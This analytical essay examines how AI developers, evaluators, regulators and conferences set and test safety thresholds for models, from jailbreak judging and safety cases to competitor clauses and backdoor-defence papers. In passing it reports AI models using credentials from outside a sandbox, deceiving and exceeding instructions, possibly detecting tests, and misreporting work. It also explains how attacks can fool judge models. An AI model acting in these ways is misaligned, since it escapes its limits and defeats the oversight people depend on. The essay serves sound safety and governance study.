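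Researchers usually let another language model judge the replies. Rando and colleagues describe how this can overcount or undercount successful attacks. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. A clever attack may also cause the judge to classify a harmful reply as safe. And if a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the two will miss the same harmful replies. In the extreme case, a defence that uses the judge itself as its filter gets a perfect score by definition.

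These errors matter more as the bar gets stricter. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, a test of three million conversations produces about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. If the judge misses half of all real failures, a clean run supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, testing with that judge will never reveal them.

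An absolute bar is easier to test when it is narrowly defined. A chemist can judge whether instructions for a particular nerve agent are usable, but Rando and colleagues doubt that non-experts can tell whether bomb instructions would work. They suggest that researchers seeking scientific understanding focus on small, well-defined problems. They also mention the opposing view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than image attacks, because a developer only has to prevent one kind of behaviour, whatever the context.

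The definition must also specify whether the model has to get something right on a single try or on every one of several tries. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try gets five out of five only 86% of the time, so its failure rate is 3% under the first rule and 14% under the second. The stricter rule is usually the relevant one for a safeguard, because an attacker can rephrase a request and try again.

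### Extrapolating from small samples

Developers can estimate how often rare failures happen even when they can't run enough trials to observe them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can calculate how likely a given harmful reply is even if it would appear only once in a million tries. The developer can then measure how the probability for the worst prompt rises as more prompts are tested. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the reply, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a 1 in 100 chance.

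A developer can use this forecast to anticipate a failure that no tester has seen, at a small fraction of the cost of a million-prompt test. However, the forecast covers only the replies the developer thought to look for. It also assumes that later prompts resemble earlier ones, so it wouldn't account for a new kind of jailbreak.

Older software gives other reasons for caution. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its programmers removed six bugs. The trend implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Even if that trend held, finding the last bug would take 340,000 years. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, so a system can remain very unreliable after its visible bugs are removed.

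Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is also an extrapolation. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two fail together about once in 10 billion hours. They could actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, and a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

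Extrapolation can therefore give a good reason to delay a release when it predicts that a model will fail at scale. It is less useful for approving a release, because a prediction that the model won't fail depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the sample.

### Making the case for safety

Showing that a model passes takes an argument as well as tests, so many researchers want developers to write safety cases. British regulators formally introduced these for the nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case breaks a claim, such as "this model can't help a novice attack a power grid", into smaller claims, then gives evidence for each and the reasoning that connects them. The evidence can include test results, how the developer trained the model, and who has access to it. Critics can see which step they disagree with.

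In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find a weakness in most versions of the method written for AI. Developers write the case after they have built the model, and in effect argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only part of the evidence. A case written at the end can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

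Engineers of older systems also had a specification to check against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers discover an AI model's abilities after training, and that a supplier may update the model without telling the company that uses it. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so the argument becomes that the system is "no worse than baseline". A safety case can thus become a relative result, which doesn't show that the new system is safe unless someone has shown that the baseline is safe.

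A good record with similar products is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts, someone who began with no opinion should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, after ten safe models the chance that the eleventh is safe is 11/12, or about 92%, which would be a poor basis for accepting a risk of catastrophe.

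### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a model to a small group, count the incidents, and widen access if there are few. This solves several problems because the inputs are real, some of the attackers may be real, and there is no test for the model to detect. Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting looser requirements for some systems when they first enter service, and openly treating this as a political choice about acceptable risk.

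By their formula, after a million conversations without an incident, an observer with no other information should put the chance of getting through the next million without one at 50%, and the next nine million at only 10%. Increasing access tenfold at each step is therefore risky unless there is other evidence of safety.

Early users may not resemble later ones, especially if the developer vets them, and their experience only partly applies to an updated model. An absence of reported incidents also means little if nobody is looking carefully. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access by Claude missed one of four incidents. Anthropic found that all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The incidents look more like one repeated mistake than four independent events, which makes it hard to estimate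 a rate from them.

Staged release works best for harms that are frequent and limited, such as wrongly deleted files. It doesn't suit a harm that must never happen even once, because the first incident would reveal the problem only after that harm had occurred.

### The charge of unjustified confidence

If testing can't show that a strict bar has been met, and every workaround depends on assumptions, companies should say how sure they are that they have met it. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, April 2025) argues that they don't. The paper gives the writers' own views, though it appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence. It examines the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, focusing mostly on those of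 Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

They found that none of the five frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or provided for estimating probabilities. Several treated a model's test score as the upper limit of its abilities, although a test can establish only a lower limit. The frameworks also concentrated on dangers the companies had already identified. Anthropic's, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a risk isn't evidence that it is small.

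They wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to collapse within minutes or days of a model's release, but the best ones now last longer. The complaint about missing numbers is harder to answer, and the most serious reply comes from safety engineers. Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners they respect who oppose any use of failure probabilities for design faults. These engineers argue that nobody can measure such probabilities, so demanding them wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves. They would rather have companies adopt better practices, and an AI company could make the same argument.

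Littlewood and Strigini answer that the engineers can't show which practices are better without arguing about how often accidents would follow, which is a question of probability. They count it as a benefit if the calculation shows little ground for confidence before release. Their answer seems right. The engineers have a good case against giving a single precise figure, but a company should still say whether it thinks the risk is nearer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

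Companies have also made some progress since 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes in words how likely its claims about misalignment are to be true. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also lists limitations, including that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. This answers much of the charge that companies ignore what they might have missed.

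But graded words can reassure more than they should. If "very unlikely" meant 5% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the two claims together would leave a 2% chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards wouldn't contain. Few people would accept those odds for a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability covers untried cases, as a pass requires, but that reason will no longer hold as the models improve.

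## Who sets the bar

The company with the chemistry chatbot chose its own limit of 1 in 200 people, and its own staff would judge whether the test results met it. Most AI developers likewise decide what to measure and what result is good enough, and they lose money when a model fails.

### Better than the last model

A company's most convenient baseline is its own previous model. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, a twelvefold improvement. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3% of scenarios, and the improvement over that is only about 6%. Almost any model can look good compared with a bad predecessor, and neither comparison shows whether 3.1% is low enough for an agent with access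 to a hospital's records.

OpenAI appeared to apply an internal standard in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Cancelling a launch is presumably expensive, so the decision is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a release.

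It is less clear what the bar was. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Journal did not identify the evaluations. OpenAI may have a fixed level that the model missed, or it may require each model to do at least as well as the last one.

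These policies can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the fixed limit is that a model may misreport its work on 5% of tasks. A new model that does so on 3% of tasks, up from its predecessor's 2%, is within the limit but worse than the last one. A new model that does so on 6%, down from 8%, is an improvement but still exceeds the limit. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the company had published a limit, outsiders could check whether the later model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed.

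xAI's limits, for all their laxity, at least had numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. A company with a threshold in words has more room to decide, once it has seen the results, that the model is on the right side of it.

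In their review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with its "low" rating for misalignment risk mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, a company with poor safeguards could earn the same rating as one with excellent safeguards.

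Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Companies can also revise the bar. In the August report, Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update doesn't necessarily loosen a threshold, and a company should correct one that turns out to measure the wrong thing. But when the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and revises the threshold, outsiders need a good explanation for each change.

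Companies know more about their models than anyone else, and they can stop a release the same day. But they have an incentive to set lax limits, because a developer bears the full loss from a limit that is too strict, while much of the harm from one that is too lax falls on other people.

### Judging a model against its rivals

A company can also assess marginal risk, the risk its model adds to a baseline, instead of total risk. The baseline might be human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because catastrophes are so rare that total risk is hard to estimate. Its concern is with using competitors' models as the baseline.

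By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, some openly and some by implication. Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without comparable protection. Microsoft compared its models with available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compared its models with existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

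Meta's version was the most permissive on paper. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this would mean that neither of two equally dangerous models reached the threshold, because the catastrophe could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice.

The argument for considering rivals is serious. Suppose a competitor has released a model that will guide anyone through making a weapon. If a careful company keeps refusing such requests, a terrorist will use the competitor's model instead, and the refusals make nobody safer. Meanwhile, they frustrate some chemistry students, and the safeguards take time and money from work that would reduce risk. The careful company may also lose customers to the careless one, and with them its influence over the industry.

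To use its clause, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the rival lacked comparable safeguards, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

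To use this argument, a company must first establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, which is difficult even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. If it overestimates the rival's capabilities, it may loosen its own safeguards without good reason.

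A company must also show that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Some safeguards are secret, and others are hard to see from outside because they act during training or before release. Two companies can get equivalent protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge each other's safeguards reliably when they appear to lack rigorous methods for judging their own.

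Finally, the company must show that loosening its safeguards would add little to the total risk. For misuse, this requires that attackers know about the dangerous rival model and can easily switch to it. If an attacker has heard only of the careful company's product, weakening that product gives him help he would not have found elsewhere. Two weakly protected models must also be no more useful to an attacker than one, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because models have different strengths.

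The argument is even weaker for accidents, because their number grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose two companies each have 100 million users. Each year, bad medical advice seriously harms one user in a million with strong safeguards and ten in a million with weak ones.

| Safeguards | Users harmed a year |
|---|---|
| Both companies strong | 200 |
| One strong, one weak | 1,100 |
| Both weak | 2,000 |

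If the second company lowers its safeguards to match the first, it can truthfully claim to be no worse than its competitor, but the number of people harmed still rises by 82%. The risk of losing control of a model may also add up across models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, and with ten such models it is nearly 10%.

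### Ten small steps

Even a company that measures marginal risk perfectly can contribute to a large increase. Suppose regulators and companies accept any new model that is at most 10% riskier than the last one. After ten releases the risk has multiplied by

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6.

The next table sets the risk before the first release at 100.

| Release | Total risk | Increase over previous model | Increase over original baseline |
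|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |
| 25 | 1,083 | 10% | 983% |

Every release passes when the baseline is the previous model. A rule capping total risk at 50% above the original level would stop the fifth release. The releases can come from different companies, and with several launching models every few months, 25 releases might not take long.

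Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe this difference as one between a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and one that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which they used. If the baseline includes existing models, each new model can seem safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Alaga and Chen want developers to name their baseline, disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high. Preparation matters because a fixed baseline can show that total risk is too high but not which company should cut back.

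The Frontier Model Forum has warned that using marginal risk can lead to "risk creep". Williams and colleagues describe a faster danger, in which one company abandons a safeguard and several others immediately do the same to stay competitive. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival it follows would limit how far it lowered its own safeguards, but the least careful company would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

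References to rivals became common in AI companies' frameworks within about six months. Anthropic's original 2023 framework allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks with some version of the idea in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. These companies may well have reached it independently.

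Since then, according to the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. No company has committed to pausing first. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one, but only if the other leading developers stopped at the same time.

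Version 3 of Anthropic's framework dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top" by showing rivals that responsible development is possible. A dozen other organisations published safety frameworks after Anthropic's, which gives his argument some support. But companies can copy a rival's exceptions as easily as its safeguards, and Anthropic's flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to predict when it would stop.

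### At least as safe as the old system

Regulators accept some relative standards. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, named from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. A city replacing its trams, for example, could compare the new ones with trams already in service.

Under GAMAB, risk can only stay level or fall, because every new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. If each of ten generations happens to be 10% safer than the last, risk falls by 65%. The AI companies' clauses, however, allow risk to rise by letting a company match a careless rival. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

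Transport regulators also have better evidence about the baseline. A tram network that has run for 20 years has an accident record, and the public has had time to object to it. A language model released in March has been in use for only a few months, and there is no reliable count of the harm it has caused.

A rule that no AI model may be worse than its predecessor would be close to GAMAB, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is at least consistent with such a rule. The rule would improve on competitor clauses, but comparing failure rates would not be enough. If a new model can do three times as much damage when it misbehaves, it has to misbehave a third as often to keep the risk the same. The rule would also allow every future model to be as dangerous as the first, so someone would still have to establish that the first was acceptable.

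### Researchers and evaluators

Setting a bar involves choosing how much harm is tolerable, deciding how to test for it, judging the results and making the developer act on them. Different people could do each of these tasks.

Researchers are best placed to design the tests. They have proposed several bars, including FAR.AI's floor and the common thresholds of Anterola and colleagues, but they can't require a company to adopt any of them. Conferences have some power over what their papers may claim, but none over product releases. Much of the work a bar requires is repeating a standard test on the latest model, and researchers gain less from that than from a new method.

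Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra concludes that companies need to publish the evidence itself, because nobody can develop a standard from judgements without seeing what they are based on.

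In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" to the company's information. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Its criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company being assessed.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the catastrophic risk from its models automating research at "very low", but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company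 and a well-informed outsider could thus disagree about whether the same models had reached the company's own threshold, which suggests that the threshold was too vague or too hard to measure.

Readers can't easily settle that disagreement for themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had to leave out. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This arrangement is better than having only the company's word, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement, which is the kind of reliance Cotra warns about.

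Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. He or she notes that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and has acknowledged strong social ties between its employees and theirs. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules that apply to accountants, and also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Huo (2026) also reports questions about the field's independence and the state of its science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

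METR's published criticisms partly answer the charge that its ties make it too friendly. The complaint that it lacks authority is stronger, because METR can conclude that a report is inadequate or that a model has probably crossed a threshold, and Anthropic can still carry on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), similarly argues that outside testers can find flaws, but that changing a company's behaviour also takes measurement standards, a way to report failures to outsiders and a duty to fix them.

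### An outside grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, tries to influence companies through their reputations. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
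| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The experts graded against absolute standards, so a company can come first without earning an A. Such grades can expose weaknesses that a ranking would hide. Anthropic leads in five of the six areas and could fairly be called the safest developer in the index, but its grade for planning against existential risks is only D+.

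The grades still aren't an absolute bar for a stated use. They measure a company's practices, and good practices don't guarantee that a particular model is safe enough to run a power station. Each expert also chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a company can't work out exactly what would earn it a B. A small difference in score can change the letter grade. OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

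The institute has no commercial stake in a lenient grade, though it campaigns about AI risk and may be inclined to grade severely. It can put pressure on companies only by embarrassing them. This may have some effect, since five of the nine companies answered its survey, but a company that gets an F can still release its next model on schedule.

### A standards body run by the industry

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

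A standards body made up of AI companies would have their expertise and could update a test far faster than a legislature could. But its members might agree only to limits they already meet. Suppose five companies' models fail a jailbreak test on 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of goals, and each company votes only for a limit its own model meets. A unanimous vote could set a limit no stricter than 16%, and a simple majority could set one no stricter than 4%. Either way, the limit would reflect what the members can already do rather than how much harm that failure rate would cause.

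Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. An AI body without similar backing would depend on its members' consent, and a company that disliked a result could leave.

Elon Musk has suggested instead that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find flaws and a strong reason to look for them. Mutual testing would also give companies some of the information they need, and mostly lack, to compare their own risks with a rival's. But a rival has an equally strong reason to exaggerate what it finds, so someone neutral would have to check the results.

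### What the laws require

Governments can order a developer to suspend a model, which no evaluator or industry group can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, under an export-control directive that cited national security. But an order about one model doesn't set a level that other developers can design to, and a government may have its own reasons to favour speed, such as military use or competition with China.

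Legislators have mostly avoided setting an acceptable level of risk themselves. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their own thresholds, and must justify any major change to the framework. A developer with lax thresholds can comply by publishing and following them.

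New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the state legislature first passed would have gone further and banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban was worded as an absolute bar, but courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Later amendments replaced the ban with the duty to publish and report.

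The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a complete bar. Signing it is voluntary, but is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must set out criteria for each major risk in advance, normally as measurable tiers. They must also justify the level of risk they consider acceptable, leave a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk exceeds that level. The company still proposes the level, but must defend it to a regulator.

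Even this code leaves some room for relative standards. Williams and colleagues read it as letting a company consider openly available models when deciding how well to protect its own model from theft. This makes some sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free to download. The researchers found it less clear whether a company could use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse or accidents.

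Transformer's 4 December 2026 survey of legislation pending in the US Congress found three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI backed an earlier version, which would have required developers to accept outside evaluators.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
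- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

Such proposals differ in an important way in who has the burden of proof. Showing that a model meets a strict bar takes far more testing than showing that it misses one. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous before blocking its release, a model that nobody has tested properly goes ahead, whereas it has to wait if the developer must prove that it is safe. Even with identical limits, these rules would lead to opposite decisions whenever there is little evidence, which for new models is most of the time.

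This is one reason a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress drew criticism in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the draft would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model while overriding significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. A high burden of proof protects developers from arbitrary orders, a fair concern after the suspension of Fable 5, but it also gives them less reason to pay for tests that might show their models to be unsafe.

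### The people who bear the risk

Measuring a failure rate takes technical expertise, but deciding how many deaths a year to tolerate in exchange for a useful product does not. Experts have no special claim to make that decision. The people exposed to the risk have a strong claim, even though most of them know little about jailbreaks. The public could debate the question and settle on a limit, such as one expected death every ten years, and engineers could then work out what jailbreak success rate that limit permits.

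Most of the scientists who commented on the cancelled OpenAI release wanted someone other than the company to make the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but called for independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to lead on regulation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose maker knows its brakes sometimes fail.

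The comparison with car brakes is useful partly because all brakes sometimes fail. Drivers accept cars because failures are rare and governments set braking requirements for every manufacturer. Baronchelli notes that the information released so far doesn't show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. Without knowing that likelihood, the public can't tell whether OpenAI held back an unsafe model or one that was slightly less safe than its predecessor.

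For now, the public influences the bar mainly through elections and lawsuits. The *AI Safety Index* describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. A court may have to decide how much care a developer owed its users, and the developer may well point to what its competitors were doing.

A similar defence failed in *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932. Tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about, and the owner argued that few tugs carried radios. The appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Williams and colleagues raise a related possibility. If a worker is exposed to asbestos at several mines and any two would have been enough to make him ill, some courts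 hold every mine liable, even though no mine could have prevented the illness alone. Courts might apply the same reasoning to an AI company that weakened its safeguards because a rival's were weaker, and the company's earlier, stronger safeguards would be evidence that it had foreseen the danger.

Courts can consider the facts of each case, which a fixed threshold can't, and the prospect of damages gives a company a reason to be careful before anyone sues. But a company can't lose more than it owns. That may be enough for a harm of $1 billion, but no developer could pay for one that kills a million people, so for harms that large the threat of damages would be a weak substitute for a limit set beforehand.

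## What peer review could require

A conference can't stop a company from releasing a model, but its reviewers decide which papers it publishes, and authors write with those reviewers in mind. If reviewers expected every defence paper to state an absolute bar, most authors would soon state one. The leading conferences don't ask for this yet.

### What conferences ask for now

NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without its 16-item checklist. In 2026, authors had to state whether their claims matched their results, whether they discussed limitations, and whether they reported error bars and the computing resources they used. The item on safeguards covers the responsible release of risky models, not how well a proposed defence works. Authors may mention an ambitious goal if they make clear that they haven't reached it, but they don't have to say how far they are from reaching it.

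The instructions to reviewers favour comparisons. NeurIPS asks whether a submission addresses a difficult task "in a better way than previous work". AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lists results similar to the baselines as an example of a contribution that is not significant. A careful demonstration that an existing defence is good enough for hospitals could therefore score badly. ICML has reviewers grade soundness separately from significance. It asks them whether even modest improvements could be useful in practice, but not what level of performance a particular use requires.

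The NeurIPS category "Use-Inspired" comes closest to an absolute bar. Papers in it should address a real need of people outside the conference and choose metrics to suit that need. Researchers could use the failure rate those people require, though NeurIPS doesn't tell them to.

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, asks papers on the security of machine learning to describe the attackers, the parts of the system they could target, and how general and practical the attack is. Authors must also share their code and data when they submit, or explain why they can't. But the conference doesn't ask for a numerical attack budget or a target level.

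### What defence papers leave out

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training, often by adding altered examples to the training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences.

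| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Released source code | About 80% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Reported accuracy on ordinary inputs | 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Tested on ImageNet, a large and varied picture collection | About 20% |
| Reported how long the defence takes to run | About 5% |

The share of papers that considered an adaptive attacker was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Neither figure measures how hard the authors tried to break their own defences.

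Many papers also omit the attack's success rate without the defence, though Abad and colleagues don't say how many. This omission can hide the fact that an attack rarely worked in the first place. In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, two of the five attacks rarely worked on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, so a defence that did nothing would have looked excellent against them.

Leaving out accuracy on ordinary inputs can mislead just as badly. Abad and colleagues re-tested 15 defences, partly on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of object. With 0.5% of the training pictures poisoned, a defence called AIBD cut attack success to 0%, while another called PDB left it at 34.3%. Ranking the two by attack success alone would favour AIBD, but the classifiers it protected got only 3.5% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 64.6% for PDB.

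### Results before and after mitigation

Reports from AI companies have had a similar gap. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish test results from both before and after mitigation. The first set measures what a model could do for an attacker who got past every safeguard, and the second measures how well the safeguards work. Most of the companies they examined published only one set.

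They illustrated the point with four models that are now old. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated each model's knowledge from chemistry questions too harmless to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions right | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
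| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A thief who stole o1's parameters and removed its refusals would gain more than one who did the same with Gemini 1.5 Pro, because o1 scored much higher on knowledge. The last column alone makes the two models look about equally safe. Bowen and colleagues applied limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. They call these limits arbitrary and use them only to show how the two results can be used together.

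Some developers may not want to publish a precise score for dangerous knowledge. Bowen and colleagues would have these developers at least report whether the model exceeds a threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to test the unprotected model themselves.

The equivalent for a defence paper takes little extra work. Authors can run the same attack with and without the defence and report both success rates, which shows readers the relative gain and how often the attack still succeeds.

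### Better benchmarks

A defence paper also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

One of their ten recommendations is to combine a benchmark score with how often people make such requests:

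(1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries.

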